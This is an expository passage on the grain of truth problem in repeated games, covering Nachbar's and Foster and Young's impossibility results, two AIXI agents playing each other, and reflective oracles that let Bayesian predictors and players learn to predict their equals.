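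The best reply to an opponent known to use g_10, for instance, is g_9. Defecting in round 9 earns 5 instead of 3 while the opponent is still cooperating. Defecting in round 8 earns 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 over rounds 8 and 9, less than the 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 from waiting. Against g_∞, permanent cooperation is worth 30 and immediate defection only 14. If both players give positive weight to every member of the class, both have a grain of truth, and they either cooperate forever or defect forever from some round on.

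Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat to this class destroys the property. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. A player who thinks the opponent is likely playing it has a reason to cooperate again after a round of defections, because the opponent might return to cooperation. If the opponent keeps defecting, the player should give up. This best reply is outside the class, because grim triggers never forgive and tit-for-tat returns to cooperation only after the opponent does. One can add the reply to the class, but then the players must consider replies to that strategy too, and so on.

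### Why variety of belief conflicts with best replies

Nachbar (1996) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (final version published in 1997) that for many games, broadening the prior cannot solve this problem.

Fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, illustrates the difficulty. Each player forecasts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of past moves and makes the best reply. A player whose forecasts follow Laplace's rule acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the opponent is tossing a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. In matching pennies, if both players show heads when indifferent, A begins with HHHTTTT and B with HTTTTTH. The share of heads tends to one half for both players, so each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin and ignoring past moves. In fact, both choose every move by a fixed rule that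 responds to past moves.

Nachbar's theorem concerns any attempt to do better by enlarging the set of strategies that the players consider possible. Ideally, the sets of strategies that the players anticipate from each other would have the following properties.

*Learnability.* If the players use any strategies from the two sets, each learns to predict the other.

Under caution, a player who anticipates a strategy also anticipates trivial variants of it, such as the one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads. Under symmetry, the two players anticipate the same kinds of strategy in each other.

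*Purity* requires that if a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a deterministic one that makes only moves the first might have made. The deterministic strategy is simpler, so it would be odd to leave it out.

*Consistency* means that each player's set contains a best reply to that player's own beliefs. A player can then optimise without doing anything the opponent has ruled out.

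In matching pennies, these properties contradict each other. By purity, A's set contains some deterministic strategy s. Let s′ be the strategy for B that works out what s would do after the same history and shows the opposite side. Describing s′ takes only a few more lines than describing s, so caution and symmetry put s′ in B's set. If A plays s and B plays s′, A loses every round. But by learnability, A would come to predict B's moves and could then win by showing the other side. So s could be a best reply to A's beliefs only if A were so sure that B is not using s′ that no number of losses could change A's mind, which would violate learnability.

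Since s could be any deterministic strategy in A's set, none of them is a best reply. A randomising strategy in the set cannot be one either. If it were, every deterministic strategy it might turn into would also be a best reply, and by purity one of these is in the set. A's set therefore contains no best reply, and consistency fails. The strategy s′, which Nachbar later called an "evil twin" of s, is Putnam's construction used as an opponent.

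Nachbar gives an example with only three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin in every round. Each player gives some probability to the opponent using each of them. A player who sees a long run of heads should start to exploit it, but none of the three strategies responds to the opponent's moves, so the best reply is outside the set. One best reply is to treat the opponent's first move as a sign of a constant strategy and exploit that strategy from then on.

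Suppose both players do this and both happen to show heads first. A then shows heads forever, hoping to match, and B shows tails forever. A sees B play one head followed by tails and concludes that B is tossing a fair coin. Against a fair coin every strategy is equally good, so A has no reason to stop showing heads. A loses every round from the second on and attributes each loss to chance.

Enlarging the set of strategies that the players anticipate does not by itself bring the best reply into the set. If they anticipate all strategies that remember the last k rounds, the best reply needs a longer memory. If they anticipate all strategies that a program can carry out, no program can carry out the best reply. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but no prior makes it learnable, because for any forecasting rule there is an opponent who does the opposite of what it predicts.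 Nachbar compares his result with Dawid's 1985 observation that a Bayesian's own forecasting rule tends to be more complicated than any of the processes the Bayesian considers possible. M is an example, since it averages over programs but is not computable.

The theorem holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games no matter how patient the players are. If the players are sufficiently impatient, it also holds for every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than the alternatives. The final version of Nachbar's argument, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), replaced the various requirements for variety with a single condition called CSP. It also showed that the conflict remains if the players may randomise and settle for slightly less than the best payoff.

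Nachbar (1996) claimed only that failure to predict "cannot be ruled out", not that it must occur or is even likely. *Belief Learning* likewise treats the result as a limit on the models one can construct, not as a proof that play fails to converge. Players can converge even if their beliefs are inconsistent, as they do in many games under variants of fictitious play. The learnability condition is also demanding, since it requires each player to predict the opponent under every combination of anticipated strategies, including many that no optimising player would use. Norman (2022) argues that only optimal play has to be learnable, and that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices. The theorem therefore mainly undermines the idea that an open mind is enough, because players who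 both optimise and predict must already have excluded some strategies that seem at least as plausible as the ones they kept.

### Payoffs that the opponent does not know

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that for some games no way of learning works, so replacing Bayesian priors with a cleverer method is not a general answer to Nachbar. They assume that neither player knows exactly what the other wants, but make no assumption about the players' beliefs or how the players form them.

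In their example, the players of matching pennies win small treats instead of dollars. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the coins differ, B wins a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much he likes each treat, but not how much the other player likes it.

To see what this changes, start with the payoffs in the table above and add to each a small random amount between −0.01 and 0.01, drawn once before the game begins. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts added to A's payoffs for heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, with A's move first. A is now indifferent only if the probability that B shows heads is exactly

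p = (2 + d − b) / (4 + a − b − c + d).

This number lies between 0.495 and 0.505, and the random draw fixes it before the first round. A's forecasts depend only on the history, since A's own tastes carry no information about B's. After any given number of rounds there are finitely many possible histories, so A could have reached only finitely many forecasts. The chance that a number drawn from a continuous range equals one of them is zero. So with probability 1, A is never indifferent and never randomises, and the same is true of B.

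If the players care only about the current round, one of them predicts badly in every round. Both make definite moves, and one of them loses. The loser chose the side that was better according to his forecast, so he gave the opponent's actual move a probability of at most 0.505, although the opponent was certain to make it. His error was at least 0.495. Since this happens in every round, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also stays far from equilibrium, which would require both players to randomise. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players cannot learn equilibria that require randomising.

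Foster and Young extended this result to players who plan ahead. The proof is harder for such players because they might use threats and other conditional plans that are predictable without randomising. Suppose both players predicted well over a long stretch of rounds. The game is nearly zero-sum, so if one player expected to come out well ahead, the other would foresee a loss and could avoid it by tossing a fair coin. Neither can therefore expect to gain much. But if either player were almost certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it and could gain substantially by winning that round and tossing coins afterwards. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. This again requires a player's payoffs to satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero.

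The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires each player to use every available move with positive probability. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and their play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds no matter how patient the players are or how they learn from what they observe.

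An observer might not notice anything wrong, because the frequencies of heads and tails can still match those of an equilibrium, and each player's moves can look random to someone who does not know his tastes. Foster and Young's proof also depends on a strict sense of "rational", in which players always take the better option, however small its advantage. If players accepted a tiny loss, they could randomise whenever the options were nearly equal, and the proof would fail. Their result is therefore a less serious obstacle than Nachbar's for anyone satisfied with an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

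### Two AIXI agents

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined by adding decisions to Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are programs that receive the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs by length, as M does, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It is a Bayesian player with an extremely broad prior, which might suggest that two AIXI agents would learn to predict each other.

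AIXI is harder to compute than the worlds it considers. It estimates future reward from ratios, as M does its forecasts, so these estimates are limit-computable in the formulation that Leike uses in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Choosing between two actions, however, requires determining which estimate is higher in the limit. If the true values are equal, their approximations may keep swapping order, so the choice may never settle. Leike therefore places exact AIXI at most one level above limit-computable, which means that a program with a halting oracle could approximate its choices in the limit. An agent that is allowed a loss of up to epsilon can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better. It eventually stops switching as the approximations converge, so this version is limit-computable, though neither version is computable.

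AIXI does not randomise, so a program that described a world containing a second AIXI would have to give that agent's actual next move a probability of 1. Running the program until some move's probability passed 1/2 would reveal the move, which would make AIXI computable. Since AIXI is incomputable, in general no program in the mixture describes such a world. Each of the two agents therefore wrongly assumes that a program generates everything outside it, including its opponent. As Leike and colleagues remark, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents cannot both be more powerful than each other.

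As a result, neither agent's prior is guaranteed to contain a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer applies. That alone does not prove that the agents play badly. Suppose two identical agents play a coordination game in which both win a dollar if their coins match and both lose one if they differ. They begin with the same move, see the same result, and so make the same move again, which means they win every round whatever they believe about each other.

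Bayesian players do worse in matching pennies. Suppose that two AIXI-like agents know the rules, care only about the current round, and are unsure only of the opponent's strategy, so that each averages over programs for playing the game. Like M, such an agent cannot be computable, because a program could then calculate its moves and beat it every time. In each round one of the two agents loses, and the loser gave the opponent's actual move a probability of at most 1/2. At least one agent loses infinitely often, so its forecasts provably never converge to the truth. The theory does not rule out one agent losing every round, although it would have broken even on average by flipping a fair coin.

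The argument does not carry over directly to AIXI as Hutter defined it. AIXI does not know the rules, and under some of its hypotheses the opponent's coin depends on AIXI's current move. It might conclude that it will lose whichever side it shows, and so predict its own losses correctly.

Hutter's 2009 list of open problems in universal induction includes the underlying question, which Leike and colleagues call the grain of truth problem. The task is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best replies of Bayesian players whose priors range over that same class. The strategies in a single Nash equilibrium trivially include these best replies, since each player is certain of the other's strategy and replies to it, but such players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies also contains every best reply, but Wyeth and colleagues note that it is uncountable,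 so no prior can give each member positive weight. The computable strategies are countable, but their best replies are in general not computable. In 2009 the only known solutions were small examples such as the grim triggers. A large class, whose members may all consult one reflective oracle, was not found until 2016.

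## Reflective oracles and a predictor that can model its equals (2015)

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the oracle behind that solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They wanted a form of game theory that treats players as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds, and needs no separate list of them. That same year, Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used the oracle to build a counterpart of M whose hypotheses include worlds that contain the predictor itself.

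### Why a stronger oracle is not enough

A halting oracle cannot determine whether programs that use it halt, so giving one to M's hypotheses only moves the problem up a level. Kusum points out that this happens with every oracle that gives fixed answers. If the hypotheses can consult such an oracle, a program that can also consult it can approximate the resulting predictor's forecasts only in the limit.

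Simulation does not work either. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

If an oracle predicts the output of programs that can call it, it must sometimes answer at random, because a program can call the oracle on itself and return the opposite of the prediction. A reflective oracle may answer at random only where a definite answer could lead to a contradiction.

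### The definition

The programs in this framework can flip coins and can call an oracle O, which returns 0 or 1. A query to O consists of a program T, an input string x, and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The query is roughly the question of whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may itself call O. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query.

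- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, O answers 1 with certainty.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0 with certainty.

In all other cases O may give either answer or choose at random, with fresh randomness for each call.

Suppose T always outputs a bit, and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0 at a threshold of 0.4. Its answer is unconstrained only at exactly 0.3. Now suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever in the remaining cases. The oracle must answer 1 below 0.3 and 0 above 0.5, and its answer is unconstrained from 0.3 to 0.5.

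Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which the oracle constructed in 2015 also satisfies. Every program and input must have a single number q at which the oracle's answer switches from 1 to 0, and the oracle may answer at random only at q. In the example, q lies somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. We can think of q as the probability that T outputs 1 after the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two bits. The rest of this section uses the stricter definition.

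The conditions are circular, because T's output probabilities depend on O's answers and those answers depend on the output probabilities. It is therefore not obvious that any oracle satisfies them, and more than one may do so. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2 and returns the oracle's answer. The oracle is consistent on this query if it always answers 1, always answers 0, or tosses a fair coin.

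### The program that does the opposite

Let T be a program that queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If the oracle returns 1 with probability s, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − s.

If s were below 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle would then have to answer 1 with certainty, making s equal to 1, a contradiction. If s were above 1/2, T would output 1 with probability below 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, making s equal to 0, also a contradiction. That leaves s = 1/2, which satisfies the definition. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by flipping a fair coin.

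The coin can be biased for other thresholds. If T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, and then outputs the opposite of the answer, the same reasoning implies that T must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

Repeated queries do not let the program contradict the oracle either. Suppose it makes the threshold-1/2 query 1,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority answer. If the oracle answered 1 with probability above 1/2, the program would output 0 more often than 1, and the oracle would then have to answer 0 every time. A probability below 1/2 fails by the symmetric argument, so the oracle must again answer 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

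### Why such an oracle exists

A graph shows the consistent answer for the program that does the opposite. The horizontal axis is s, and the vertical axis is the answer probability that the definition requires for that s. The required probability is 1 when s is below 1/2 and 0 when s is above it. The oracle is consistent where the required probability equals s, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. At s = 1/2 the definition permits every answer probability, so a vertical line joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at a height of 1/2. Without that line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

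Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano extend this argument to all programs and queries at once. They start from two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query. The other gives each program a value, which is meant to be its probability of outputting 1. From any two such lists, one forms new ones by these rules:

1. A program's new value depends on its first step. If the program flips a coin, its new value is the average of the old values of the two programs it may turn into. If it calls the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed answer probability. An ordinary step passes on the old value of the program it leads to, and a program that stops gets the bit it has written.
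2. The new answer probability for a query is 1 if the program's old value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any answer probability is allowed.

A pair of lists describes a reflective oracle if applying these rules to it can return the same pair. Such a pair exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires that mixtures of two permitted results, and limits of sequences of permitted results, are also permitted. Both conditions hold because the oracle may randomize its answer in cases of equality. Kakutani's theorem is also a standard way to prove that games have Nash equilibria.

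For a program that runs forever, the first rule requires only that each stage of the computation have the same value as the next, so many values fit. The fixed point contains one of these values, and the oracle uses it to fill in the missing probability.

A more elementary proof covers finite sets of n queries in which each program makes at most B oracle calls, all to queries in the set. The proof turns the queries into a game with one main player per query, who chooses 1 or 0. The player's expected payoff is the program's probability of outputting 1 if the player chooses 1, and the threshold p if the player chooses 0. The player therefore prefers 1 exactly when the definition requires the answer 1. Additional players supply the answers to the programs' own oracle calls, and a variant of matching pennies forces them to choose 1 with the same probability as the main players they stand in for.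 In every Nash equilibrium, the main players' choices are the answers of a reflective oracle. The game has n(2B + 1) players, so the program that does the opposite needs three. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can calculate the oracle's answers for such a set.

### A reflective oracle that a program can approximate

The general proof gives no way to calculate the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates a reflective oracle in the limit. It lists all queries and searches through tables of possible answers. At stage k, each table gives answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k).

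To test a table, the algorithm runs each program in those queries for k steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table and abandoning any run that needs an answer the table lacks. The runs that finish give lower bounds on the programs' output probabilities. If these bounds force an answer that differs from the table's, the algorithm rejects the table. Otherwise, it looks for a table at the next stage that agrees with this one up to rounding, and goes back a stage if every such table fails.

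The search can always continue, because rounding the answers of an actual reflective oracle gives tables that pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the procedure returns to it only finitely often. The entries therefore settle, and their limits form a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to the stricter definition and to alphabets with more than two symbols.

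No reflective oracle can be computable. If one were, a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about that program. It could then output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 if not. Because the program uses no randomness, the oracle's answer would have to be certain, and an estimate within 1/3 would be accurate enough for the program to contradict it.

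A similar argument shows that a limit-computable reflective oracle cannot be used to decide which programs halt. If it could, a program could work out where the approximations to the oracle's answers settle, and again do the opposite. This oracle is therefore weaker than a halting oracle, although it answers questions about programs that call it. With such an oracle, the forecasts of the predictor described next are limit-computable, like those of M.

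### Building the predictor

Each hypothesis is now a program that receives the bits so far and returns the next one, possibly after calling the oracle. Many of these programs never return a bit on some inputs. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replace each program T with a program N that always returns a bit. N starts with a threshold of 1/2 and flips a fair coin. On heads, N queries the oracle about T at the current threshold and returns the answer. On tails, N uses the oracle's answer to move the threshold up to 3/4 or down to 1/4, then flips again. Each later move is half the size of the one before.

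Suppose q is 0.3. The oracle answers 0 at the threshold 1/2, 1 at 1/4, 0 at 3/8, 0 at 5/16 and 1 at 9/32. N stops at these thresholds with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Its probability of returning 1 is therefore 1/4 + 1/32 + ..., the binary expansion of 0.3. N needs two rounds on average and finishes with probability 1, even if T would run forever, because N never runs T. If T always returns a bit, N has the same output probabilities as T. Otherwise, N gives each bit at least as much probability as T does.

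The same search can narrow q to an interval of length 1/1,024 with ten queries, and more queries can make the interval arbitrarily short. A program can't use this search to establish that q is exactly 1/2, because a random answer at the threshold 1/2 looks the same as a definite one. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the definition avoids the contradiction by limiting what programs can find out in this way.

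To forecast the bit after a string x, the reflective Solomonoff predictor picks a program at random, with short programs more likely, and converts it as above. It accepts the converted program with the probability that it would have produced x, and otherwise starts over. It then runs the accepted program on x and outputs the resulting bit. This procedure, called rejection sampling, has the same effect as Bayes' rule.

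Suppose there were only two hypotheses, with weight 3/4 on a fair coin and 1/4 on a program that always outputs 1. If the predictor picks the coin after seeing the string 111, it accepts it with probability 1/8. If it picks the other program, it always accepts it. It therefore picks and accepts the coin with probability 3/32 and the other program with probability 8/32, so an accepted program is the coin with probability 3/11. The probability that the next output is 1 is then 3/11 × 1/2 + 8/11, or about 0.86.

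Rejection sampling works only if a program can draw hypotheses with exactly the required weights. A program can only approximate the usual weights for Solomonoff induction, 2^(−K), from below, so the method doesn't work for them, as noted in a comment on the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough*. Wyeth and colleagues give a construction that also works for these weights.

Write m(x) for the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to x. A program can approximate m from below, but the forecast m(x1)/m(x) is a ratio of two rising estimates, which caused the difficulty with M. Wyeth and colleagues therefore define a program Q that refers to itself. Let ζ(x) be the probability that Q gives to x after the oracle has filled in any missing probability. On input x, Q outputs 1 with probability m(x1)/ζ(x) and 0 with probability m(x0)/ζ(x). Q can estimate ζ(x)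 to any precision by querying the oracle about Q's own behaviour on shorter strings, so it now divides a rising estimate by a number it can calculate. Filling in missing probability never reduces the probability of a bit, so

ζ(x1) ≥ ζ(x) · m(x1)/ζ(x) = m(x1),

and the same holds for x0. The result may differ from the exact Bayesian mixture, but it gives every string at least the probability that the mixture gives it, which is all that the convergence proof needs.

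### What the predictor can learn

Both versions of the predictor are programs that call the oracle, so each is one of its own hypotheses. M also belonged to its own mixture, but other hypotheses could not in general use its forecasts. Kusum proves that other hypotheses can use the reflective predictor's forecasts. If a program can calculate a world's probabilities from approximations to those forecasts, that world is in the hypothesis class.

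The convergence theorem then also holds for this predictor. Let μ be any world that a program with access to O can generate, and let K(μ) now be the length of the shortest such program. The predictor gives μ weight 2^(−K(μ)), so it assigns every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the string's probability under μ. The other steps of Solomonoff's proof do not depend on how the hypotheses are computed, so the expected sum of squared errors is again at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2, even if the world contains copies of the predictor.

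The reflective predictor can also predict whatever M could. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the class contains every computable world, because the oracle has nothing to fill in when a program always returns a bit. Using M(x) in place of m(x) in the construction of Q also produces a member of the class that gives every string at least as much probability as M does. On any sequence, the reflective predictor's log loss therefore exceeds M's by at most a constant.

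Suppose that at each step a world outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs a copy of the predictor on the history and outputs the copy's bit. If the predictor assigns probability f to a 1, the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5f. By the theorem, the difference between the two goes to zero, so f approaches 0.4, the only value at which they are equal. The copy consults the oracle about this world instead of simulating it, so there is no infinite regress.

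### The contrarian world with an oracle

A contrarian world asks the oracle whether the reflective predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is above or below 1/2. It outputs 0 if the probability is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. This world is a short program with access to O, so the convergence theorem applies. In Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor's solution, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being 1.

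The predictor may need some time to reach this point. Suppose the contrarian program has a weight of 0.01 and the other hypotheses together assign probability 0.7 to a 1. The predictor's probability for a 1 is then at least 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.693, whatever the contrarian program predicts. The world outputs 0 with certainty, so the forecast is badly wrong. But the contrarian program predicted the 0 correctly, so its weight rises from 0.01 to about 0.033.

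Suppose its weight has later reached 0.6, while the other hypotheses still assign probability 0.7 to a 1. If the world were certain to output 0, the forecast would be 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the world would have to output 1. If the world were certain to output 1, the forecast would be 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88, and the world would have to output 0. The only consistent forecast is 1/2. The oracle then randomizes its answers so that the world outputs 1 with probability about 0.37, since 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.28 is about 0.5.

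The theorem limits how long the first kind of error can last. Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the world outputs a definite bit and the squared error is above 0.25. If the contrarian program takes 200 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 69.3, so the expected number of such steps is at most 277. After the last such step, the forecast is always exactly 1/2, and the true probability also approaches 1/2.

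M's forecasts also tended to 1/2 in its own contrarian world, but anyone who knew the rule and M's forecasts could have predicted every bit there. In the new world, someone who knows the rule can't do much better than the predictor, because the oracle's random answers determine what the world does. The reflective predictor's total log loss over the whole future is at most 200 bits higher than that person's.

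### The world that remains outside

This success depends on how the world handles a forecast of exactly 1/2. The contrarian world built against M was deterministic and output a 1 on a tie. Suppose a world could read the reflective predictor's exact forecast and follow the same rule, outputting a 1 if the forecast is 1/2 or less and a 0 otherwise. Every bit would then be certain, and the forecast would be wrong by at least 1/2 at every step. The squared errors would add up to infinity, which the theorem rules out for every world in the class. So no program with access to the oracle generates this world.

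The reflective predictor fails there just as M did. By the same calculation, its forecasts tend to 1/2, and the outcome it considers more likely never occurs. The oracle excludes this counterexample from the class but does not enable the predictor to forecast it correctly.

Kusum's result on approximate forecasts helps show which worlds belong to the class. A world almost as abrupt as the excluded one might output 1 with certainty if the forecast is below 0.49 and 0 with certainty if it is above 0.51. In between, the probability of a 1 falls linearly from 1 to 0. A program can calculate this probability from approximations to the forecast, so the world belongs to the class, and the forecasts converge to 1/2. A world that jumps at exactly 1/2 would have to distinguish 1/2 from numbers arbitrarily close to it, which no finite number of oracle calls can do reliably.

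No predictor could cover the excluded world, because no forecast is correct there, as in the example of the rain that makes every forecast wrong. The reflective oracle limits the class to worlds in which a correct forecast exists, which seems a reasonable restriction for a theory of prediction. It is a good model of worlds that respond to forecasts with some noise or limited precision, but a poorer model of an opponent who reads a published forecast, since a number rounded to a whole per cent is easy to read exactly.

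Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expected that real systems would have to treat some mathematical facts as uncertain when predicting other predictors. Stopping the search for a limit-computable oracle after a fixed number of steps and using the answers found so far would make the predictor computable, and Putnam's construction would then produce a computable sequence that it never learns. The theory also assumes that the predictor and all its copies consult the same oracle, which matters more when several agents choose actions.

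## Bayesian players who share one reflective oracle (2016 to 2025)

The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same set. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed the set of all strategies that programs with access to one reflective oracle can carry out. Two of them later joined Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter to write a longer version, dated 2024 and released in 2025. They repaired parts of the argument and proved a result that Leike and colleagues had only asserted.

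A strategy in this set is a program that takes the history one player has seen and returns that player's next move. The program may call the oracle O. If it sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the moves, as it did for the hypotheses of the reflective predictor. One can therefore list the whole set by listing all programs, without determining which ones halt. For any reflective oracle, the set contains every computable strategy.

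### Best replies and ties

Suppose player A believes that player B follows a particular strategy in the set. From A's point of view, the game and B's strategy together form a world that responds to A's moves. A program with access to O can calculate the probabilities in this world to any precision, and from them the expected payoff of each move.

Discounting keeps the calculation manageable even though it involves an infinite future. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each round of delay multiplies them by 0.9, everything more than 100 rounds away makes up less than 0.003 per cent of the total weight. The program can ignore those rounds and still bound the error.

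Ties are harder, as they were for AIXI. If both moves are worth exactly 0.5, a program that waits for one to have a higher value will wait forever.

A single query to the oracle solves the problem. Write V(heads) and V(tails) for the values of the two moves, and let T be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2.

A asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1. If tails is better, the probability is below 1/2 and the oracle must answer 0. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either move is a best move. With more than two moves, A compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

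A's best reply may therefore involve randomising, although A gains nothing by doing so. A deterministic best reply also always exists, but Leike and colleagues point out that it is typically outside the set. To break every tie in a fixed way, a program would have to recognise ties, which it cannot do by querying the oracle.

The same method works for players who know each other's strategies. Each player's program obtains descriptions of all the players' programs, including its own, and calculates the best reply to the others. This definition is circular, but each program can query the oracle about the others' moves instead of running their programs. The resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They are also best replies after histories that never occur in equilibrium, so they do not depend on threats that a player would be unwilling to carry out.

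### A belief about all the strategies

Players who do not know each other's strategies need a belief that covers every strategy in the set, such as a weighted average of them all. If the weights are computable and add up to 1, this average is itself a strategy in the set. The usual weights, which favour short programs, add up to less than 1, so for these Wyeth and colleagues use the self-referring program Q, which they also used to obtain a version of the reflective predictor.

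Suppose A's belief about B covers only two strategies, with weight 0.4 on tossing a fair coin and 0.2 on always showing heads. In the first round, the weighted average gives heads a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4 and tails a probability of 0.2. Q outputs heads and tails with these probabilities and otherwise runs forever, so the oracle has to divide the remaining 0.4 between them. If it adds 0.1 to heads and 0.3 to tails, both have a probability of 0.5.

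If the first move is heads, the weighted average assigns probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.3 to two heads in a row and 0.1 to heads followed by tails. To get probabilities for the second move, Q divides both numbers by the probability of heads in the first round, which is 0.5 only because of how the oracle filled in Q's missing output. Q can find this probability by querying the oracle about itself, because it has access to its own description. It then outputs heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.2, and the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between them.

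The completed probability of two heads is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the weighted average found earlier. The same holds for longer histories. The process is not circular, because Q never runs itself and queries only histories shorter than the present one.

The completed strategy, written ζ (zeta), belongs to the set and dominates every strategy in it, with the dominated strategy's weight as the constant.

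Suppose every player believes that each opponent plays ζ. Each player then makes the best reply to this belief. Since ζ is in the set, the set also contains a best reply to it. ζ therefore gives positive weight to the strategies that the players actually use, so every player's belief contains a grain of truth. The definition of ζ doesn't depend on what the players want or how they choose, so one can define the belief first and the replies afterwards.

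### Players who know the game

Players with such beliefs satisfy the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Therefore, in a repeated game where they know their own payoffs and see every move, their play comes to resemble that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. They do not need to experiment deliberately or know what their opponents want.

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that this followed immediately from their construction, but they had worked with a set of worlds and had not explicitly constructed the set of strategies that the theorem requires. They also wrote that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct the set of strategies and correct the claim about knowledge. For play to approach an equilibrium, all the players have to be Bayesian, but they don't have to know that the others are.

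We can use the error bound from Solomonoff's theorem to work out what happens in matching pennies. Suppose A and B care only about the current round, so each makes a definite move unless his forecast is exactly 1/2.

If both make definite moves, the loser's forecast is wrong by at least 1/2, as before. If A is indifferent and B is not, A's forecast is 1/2 although B's move is certain. Either kind of round adds at least 0.25 to the players' squared errors. But if ζ gives each player's strategy a weight of 2^(−150), the expected sum of both players' squared errors is at most about 104, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 416. In all other rounds, both players are exactly indifferent and the oracle's random answers determine their moves.

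These answers must also become nearly fair. Suppose A gives B's actual strategy a weight of 0.8, and the remaining strategies together predict heads with probability 0.6. A's forecast is then exactly 1/2 only if B's strategy shows heads with probability 0.475, because 0.8 × 0.475 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the weight of B's strategy rises to 0.98, the required probability is about 0.498. In general, the forecasts stay at 1/2 while their errors go to zero, so the true probabilities approach 1/2.

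So both players end up tossing almost fair coins, although neither had a reason to randomise. Without the oracle, at least one of two such players kept making large errors forever.

Wyeth and colleagues reach the same conclusion for players who give future payoffs a small weight. For patient players, the theorem constrains any single round less, because one round is a small part of the total payoff. A strategy can therefore depart further from a fair coin in that round and still be within epsilon of the best.

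### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Nachbar's theorem shows that, in games such as matching pennies, no set of strategies satisfies all his conditions. The oracle set satisfies most of them. Because ζ dominates the set, players who believe in ζ learn to predict any strategies from it. The set is also closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails, and it contains the best replies.

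The set violates purity, the condition that for every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic strategy in the set that makes only moves the randomising one might have made. Wyeth and colleagues give a counterexample. They number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round t, their strategy asks the oracle whether program t, given the present history, would show heads with probability above 1/2, and then shows the opposite side. If a deterministic strategy in the set is program 57, for example, the new strategy is certain to show the opposite side from it in round 57. The same holds for every other deterministic strategy in the set, so none can imitate the new strategy in every round.

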